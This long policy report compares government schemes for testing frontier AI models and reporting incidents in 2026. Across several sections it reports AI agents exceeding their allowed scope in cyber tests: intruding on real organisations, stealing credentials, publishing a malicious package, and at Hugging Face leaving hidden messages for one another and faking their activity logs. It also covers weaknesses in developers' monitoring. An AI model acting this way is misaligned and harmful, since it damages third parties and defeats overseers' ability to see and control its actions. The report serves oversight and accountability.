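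Making a test more realistic can make it harder for a model to recognise, but it can also put people outside the test at risk. AISI used to leave the internet connection on during cyber tests so that models could look for tools as a real attacker would. It also tested Anthropic's models without the cyber safeguards used for general release, as is normal when measuring ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI disclosed incidents with its own models in tests by AISI and by Irregular, a security company. AISI no longer turns the internet on by default.

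The number of repetitions also matters. Something went wrong in nine of those 43 runs (21%), so if AISI had stopped after five, it would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Its capture-the-flag scores for recent models are averages of only five runs.

The isolation of a test environment can also fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during test exercises. A testing partner had built the exercises and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. The company then scanned roughly 481 million and found no others of similar or worse severity.

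### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Developers use test results to support broader claims about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed examples. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

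Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm without the company noticing. It says the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause severe harm, and severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely to exist. If a model did try to cause harm, Anthropic says, monitoring and restrictions would probably limit the damage. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

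In October, METR published an independent review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

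Testers can check fairly directly whether a model is able to do something, at least until it saturates their tests. They have much less evidence about what a capable model would choose to do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only mean that training taught a model to do well on the benchmark. A safety case based on a model's limited abilities therefore gets weaker as models become more capable, and nothing equally solid is ready to replace it.

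METR had a similar view of another part of Anthropic's report, on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous edition did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, after a second look with far more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, which is when a threshold becomes hardest to apply.

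### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices with access similar to its staff's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the on-site inspectors of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. Embedded assessors can check things that off-site testers can't, such as whether the company's monitors cover all of its AI agents and whether anyone responds to the monitors' warnings.

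In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. The employee discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities that a tester with only a chat interface could not have found.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had much more limited access when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in in July and August. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and that they could not query the main model involved. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

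Both companies have since promised more. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis.

Anthropic can still redact confidential information, which greatly affected METR's first assessment under high access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it could speed up other developers. That concern is plausible for research methods, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter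 most. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. In an earlier pilot with four companies, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where METR noted it.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models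 try to subvert OpenAI's controls.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which set detailed limits on publication. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. The restriction on information from employees protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but also makes it harder to publish a concern that only employees know about.

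NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to accept any.

Charnock and colleagues propose firmer terms, under which assessors would work continuously, see whatever the company's own risk staff can see, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, if the board didn't resolve them, to a government body.

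The current programmes also concentrate on misalignment and on how companies use AI internally. None of OpenAI's four assessments is mainly meant to find out whether a criminal could use a model to attack a hospital or design a pathogen. To assess those dangers, governments still depend mostly on tests like AISI's and SecureBio's, and on whether developers are willing to provide a version of the model without its safeguards.

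## Who can require a test and who sees the results

Nearly all the tests described so far depended on the developer's consent, which is least reliable when the developer expects a bad result or has a launch date to meet.

A government that wants to rely on more than developers' consent has to decide whether to make testing compulsory, who does the tests, when they happen, and which dangers they cover. It also has to decide who sees the results and whether developers must wait for them before releasing a model.

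### American testing agreements

The US government began testing frontier models by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a brief for members of Congress, points out that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

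The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to SSTI, an organisation that follows US science and technology policy, CAISI's tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and serving as industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISI was therefore supposed to help the companies and also look for dangers in their products.

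On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

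The figure of 40 evaluations is good evidence that CAISI has access and experience. It is weaker evidence of oversight, because NIST did not say how many tests came before release or whether any result led a company to delay a model. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, so a change in political priorities can change the terms of testing without a vote in Congress.

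The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it much the same role as before, now for "commercial SI systems". On November 8, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, a request that raised concerns about the centre's independence. Informal reporting would matter less if CAISSI published its results. When most of them stay confidential, outsiders can't tell whether political pressure has affected a finding.

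California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk as their own safety frameworks describe. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the assessment and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The state doesn't test the models itself and can't choose the tests.

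### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, although its testing centre had the most experience of evaluating commercial models.

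Section 3(a) sets up the classified cyber benchmark that determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency before deciding whether a model qualifies, but none of them has a veto. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a model's developer has no right to see its full result.

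The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that companies may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Section 3(b)(i) of the order partly addresses the first problem by letting a developer ask the government about a model still under development.

Under section 3(b)(ii) of the executive order, a participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would see the model first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' stage should last. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes the 30 days as the period before public release, which leaves out the partners' stage.

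Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the agencies access for two days would still be following the text. Even the full period is short for difficult tests, since one METR employee spent three weeks on part of a single company's monitoring system. The Congressional Research Service lists possible gaps in the scheme, including an insufficient review period, narrow criteria and the chance that major developers decline to take part.

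**Trusted partners, section 3(b)(iii).** Developers and the government jointly choose the organisations that get early access. This access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. But the order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access to a powerful model is also a commercial advantage, so a company left off the list has reason to ask why. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency.

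**No mandatory licence.** Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order cites none. Section 3(c) limits only the powers created by section 3, so agencies keep any power they have under other laws, such as export control. Section 5 states that the order gives nobody rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer under pressure to submit a model couldn't sue under section 3(c) alone.

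The order doesn't specify what should happen after a worrying result. It doesn't require the developer to fix anything or the agencies to inform Congress. It also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for the technical work, and warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

### The unpublished framework

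The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that an official said "many more" companies were involved in discussions. The White House reviewed the framework with companies at a staff-level meeting on August 4. The White House planned to give the details only to companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

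Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who were briefed on it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible and that officials from several agencies will run the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's employees have limited access to the model.

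Testing a nearly finished model makes sense if the aim is to find out what customers, including criminals, will be able to do with it, because an earlier version might lack abilities that later training adds. But testing at that stage comes too late to prevent an accident during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and the reported limits on employees would apply only during the review.

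The secrecy goes further than the order requires. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government didn't have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. That is legally correct, but it doesn't explain what harm publication would do. The reasons for hiding the test questions don't apply to rules on confidentiality, the choice of partners or the length of a review.

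Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued four government bodies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. The nonprofit wants the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of the content was blacked out. The pages revealed little except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

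A coalition of groups on the left and right also pressed for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules, since the White House mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer preparing its first frontier model would have to guess at rules its competitors already know.

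The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could matter a great deal to Britain, whose institute tests American models before release but has no legal right to them.

### The argument over de facto licensing

Some critics argue that the scheme is compulsory in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, bases this argument on events in June. Ten days after the order promised a voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive,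 Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

On this view, the government doesn't need a formal licence requirement, because it has shown one company what can happen and the next complies with a request. Some on the right reach the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who sees a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Axios' *AI+ Government* uses the term "shadow AI policy" for a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

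The administration responds that participation is voluntary and that the order explicitly rules out licensing. According to JURIST, officials contrast President Trump's approach of working "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what they call Biden's top-down policy. Just Security's legal analysis partly supports the administration's position, because courts would probably block a permit requirement that no statute authorized. But courts can't easily block a request, and a company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill on exports may decide that a two-week delay would hurt it less than refusing.

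The June events are strong evidence that the government can delay a release, but weaker evidence about the August framework, which didn't exist yet. Neither case shows how officials treat a developer that declines to take part. The term "licensing" fits only part of the market because the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, but the critics' description seems fair for a few leading developers of closed models.

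A proper licensing system might even treat those companies better, because it would normally have published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that without these protections officials can hold up a product to extract concessions unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress similarly worries about secret demands over what models may say. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to define the power and courts to review its use.

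NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable about what the order built. It argues that a workable compulsory system would need a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous capability, and that this is a better foundation than Biden's 2023 order, which relied on a compute threshold. The technical part of this argument seems right, since the benchmark could serve a future law as well as it serves a voluntary scheme, provided that someone outside the agencies has checked it.

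### The NSA as standard-setter, judge and customer

The Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA director's double role is serious, because a faulty benchmark could miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one without any outside expert noticing.

There is still a good case for involving the NSA. Its staff know how real attackers work, and it can compare a model with methods that no civilian tester is allowed to see. But the agency also collects intelligence from foreign computer systems, so it has its own use for a model that is unusually good at breaking into them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5 tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their professionals. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy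 director wanted access to every model but didn't name the companies taking part.

An agency that wants to use a model may still judge its dangers well, but it may prefer to keep a newly discovered method of attack secret, whereas a hospital would want the flaw it exploits fixed. Ropes & Gray points out that foreign developers could raise security concerns in their home countries by giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

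The federation's proposed assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would help mainly with technical errors. These research centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, instead wants to put a civilian agency in charge, one that Congress and the public could question.

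An expert quoted by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, considers the order's focus on cyber capabilities understandable. But that focus means that federal testing of whether models can help with biological weapons depends on the Commerce Department's older agreements, which don't require any official to make a decision about a model.

### The European Union

The EU requires testing and gives most of the work to the developer. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks it finds. Providers with models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

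The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to satisfy Article 55 in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code names four risks that every signatory to that chapter has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
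- loss of control
- harmful manipulation of people

This range is much wider than the NSA's benchmark. The code also expects outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but companies could use it to avoid outside testing by not looking very hard.

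Before placing a model on the market, a signatory normally sends the European Commission's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The public may see a summary. The developer doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report and decides for itself whether to release the model. It is still more constrained than it would be in the United States, because it has to defend its reasoning to an authority that can later penalise it.

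Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test a model itself if a company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. Executive Order 14409 gives no American federal agency an equivalent power to require a test.

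The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026, so it is too early to know how often it will use this power. A government test before release is unlikely, because the AI Office will usually learn most about a model from the report that arrives around its launch. The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it might not cover a model that an American developer used only internally, even if that model was dangerous enough to escape.

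### Britain

Testing in Britain is still voluntary. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models, and AISI later made more detailed arrangements with individual companies. The institute tests for cyber, biological and chemical misuse as well as loss of control, and publishes some of its results. But it can't require access to a model or make a company delay a release until testing is finished.

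Labour's promised bill on frontier AI has not become law, and the October 2026 addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may be a quicker route to compulsory testing. A legal power would matter mainly if a company refused a test, since those that already cooperate with AISI would probably continue to do so. Enforcement would be harder against an American developer with few staff in Britain, particularly if the US government objected to sharing the model. Matt Clifford's concern that regulation might damage the trust AISI has built is a better reason to use the power rarely than to do without it.

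### China

In China, the authorities can decide whether a service launches publicly. The company does the required security assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and officials review the filing. They publish the names of services that have completed the process but not the detailed test results.

The assessment mostly covers what a model says. In February 2024, Chinese standards officials issued a technical document that lists 31 risks and later became the basis of a national standard. The risks include content that undermines the state, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrets and violations of personal rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't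 answer.

Averages like these are badly suited to rare but severe dangers. Some of the 31 risks need only 20 questions each in the bank. If a company draws half of a 2,000-question bank at random, it will get about 10 questions on such a risk:

20 × (1,000 / 2,000) = 10

Ten questions are 1% of the sample, so a model could give unacceptable answers to all ten and still pass easily. That may be tolerable if the answers are mildly offensive jokes, but not if they are instructions that help someone make a pathogen.

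The list of 31 risks has no separate category for writing exploits or designing biological weapons. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, and China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 also discusses weapons of mass destruction, but neither document sets a test of how capable a model is in these areas. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks could therefore still pass if it refused the questions it was supposed to refuse.

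China therefore has the strongest control over public release of any country compared here, but uses it mainly to control content. The James Madison Institute cites this as a warning to the United States, arguing that a government able to veto AI products can also decide what content they may produce. The example supports publishing the test criteria and limiting them to specified dangers. It is a less convincing argument against testing models for pathogen risks, which the Chinese assessment hardly covers.

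### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of covered models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty could cover any dangerous capability, but developers don't need the ministry's approval before releasing a model. In January 2026 the ministry knew of no model that the duty covered. The country's AI safety institute can test models with their developers' cooperation.

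Japan relies on companies to cooperate. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance, but sets no fines. Japan's AI safety institute publishes guides on evaluation and red teaming, but the law doesn't require developers to follow them or submit models for testing.

### Testing regimes compared

The table includes both American federal schemes because they involve different agencies and cover different risks. "Release waits" means the rules require a developer to hold back a model until a public authority finishes its review.

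| Regime | Compulsory? | Who tests | When | Main risks | Who sees the results | Release waits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: agreements with CAISI, now CAISSI | No | The centre, with other agencies | Before and after release | National security, including cyber and biology | Government and developer; little is public | No |
| US: Executive Order 14409 | No, though critics call it compulsory in practice | Several agencies; the NSA director decides which models count | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Cyber | Government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Not formally |
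| California: SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Developer | By release, with regular reports on internal use | Catastrophic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Public summaries; state office for internal use | No |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes; signing the code is optional | Developer, often with outside evaluators; AI Office can also test | Before release and throughout the model's life | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | AI Office; the public may get a summary | No |
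| UK: agreements with AISI | No | AISI | Often before release | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control | AISI and developer; some results are public | No |
| China: assessment and filing | Yes, for public services able to influence opinion | Developer or a contractor, with official review | Before public launch | Mostly content | Authorities; the public sees a list of services | Yes |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes, but no known model met the conditions in January 2026 | Developer | Throughout the model's life | Broad risks to life, safety and basic rights | Ministry of Science and ICT | No |
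| Japan: AI law and guides | No | Developer, following official guides if it chooses | Developer decides | Broad safety risks | Developer decides | No |

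## Reporting incidents and newly found capabilities

Developers can schedule tests of a model, but an agent may break out of a test or a researcher may notice an unexpected ability at any time. Unless someone reports these events to the government, it will learn about them from the news or from the harm they cause.

The most obvious thing to report is harm that has already occurred, such as the theft of a company's data. Near misses, in which luck or a safeguard prevented serious harm, can also be reported. So can dangerous capabilities that a developer finds before anything has gone wrong, for example that its model can break a widely used cipher. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, property loss or disrupted infrastructure. Most reporting laws use similar definitions, which exclude many near misses and nearly all capability findings.

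### From detection to correction

Reporting an incident takes several steps, and several went badly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. First, someone has to detect the event. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Someone then has to classify the event by deciding whether it meets a legal definition. If it does, the developer sends the authority a first notice, usually before anyone knows the cause.

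An investigation should then establish the cause. METR and Redwood Research investigated this break-in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to events from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked.

Sharing the findings lets other companies look for the same problem. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found previously unnoticed intrusions. The last step is to fix the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automated filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

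### What the laws require

The table compares the main duties. China has no reporting rule specific to frontier models, so its row describes the general rules for cybersecurity incidents.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or basic rights; disrupted critical infrastructure; under the code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
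| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, since November 1, 2025 | Harm to a network or its data, graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most other operators | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police |
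| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No specific trigger; developers of covered models must monitor and respond to safety incidents | None for individual incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT receives the results of risk management |

The EU code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that a break-in with little damage isn't reportable.

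SB 53 requires very little information in incident reports. According to the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may, but need not, amend the report later. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary without company names.

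Employees may be the only people outside management who know about an incident. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. SB 53 protects a narrower group, mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments cut the number of people who qualify. An engineer who happened to see an agent's logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That protection may not apply if the incident is below SB 53's threshold, because it isn't illegal for a company to keep quiet about it. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

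### A worked example

Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that its agent entered an outside company's server during a test and copied a few hundred business records. Nobody was hurt and no essential service stopped. The model meets every compute threshold, and the developer has signed the EU code and sells the model in Europe.

| Rules | Is the event reportable? | Who has to report, and to whom? | Latest time |
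|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, if the breach counts as serious | Developer, to the AI Office | Day 5 |
| California | Only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Developer, to the emergency office | Day 15 |
| New York, from 2027 | Same test as California | Developer, to the new office | Day 3 |
| China | Probably not, even if the server is in China, because the damage is too small | Nobody | None |
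| South Korea | Not under the AI Basic Act; yes under the country's network law, if the victim provides online services there | Outside company, to the ministry or its internet security agency | 24 hours after the company learns of the intrusion |

If the server had controlled a power station and the agent had caused serious and irreversible disruption, the EU deadline would move up to day 2. If the intrusion met California's definition and endangered someone's life, the developer would have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In China, a leak of more than a million people's personal data would be serious enough to trigger the four-hour limit for an ordinary company.

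None of these AI rules gives the developer a deadline for telling the company whose server its agent entered. That company may have its own duty to notify regulators and customers, but this duty usually starts only when it learns of the intrusion. The developer could therefore delay those notifications by not telling the company.

The deadlines also run from discovery. If the agent had entered the server six months before day 0, the developer would have the same time to report. How soon the authorities find out therefore depends far more on the developer's monitoring than on whether the deadline is 3 days or 15.

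### The agent intrusions of 2026

SB 53 did not lead to a report of the Hugging Face break-in, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three of those categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused no harm of that kind.

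The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, since the agents may just have used every available means to complete the task. The increased risk of catastrophe seemed hardest to show.

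On August 10, a deputy director of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research published findings, summarised by Mission Local, that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. This is much stronger evidence of deception than the public had when the official spoke, though the state could still dispute that the risk of catastrophe had increased.

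As Arnold and Llerena point out, the law shouldn't require a developer to establish whether an agent deceived it or how dangerous the agent was before reporting an incident, because officials need the report to find those things out. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are surprising, that reveal advanced cyber or biological capabilities, or that show a failure of safety or security.

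State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That is plausible because the bill listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of control. But it also required an increased risk of critical harm, so the same argument could still be made.

The incident has changed some minds. OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law. In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still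 listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed to make.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. In the case with the most serious impact, a model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, from which the model stole credentials. The intrusions were harder to detect because the victims hadn't complained. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

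| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected party heard from the developer | When the developer published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | June to July | By July 21 | By July 21; Hugging Face had already detected it | July 21 |
| First three Claude intrusions | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
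| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 |

Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the first three cases by the next day. It has signed the EU code, and the code's five-day reporting deadline, counted from July 24, would have fallen on July 29. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic sent one. SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape.

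The fourth case, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it only while collecting transcripts to share with METR, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. This is good evidence for the value of outside investigation, since preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search.

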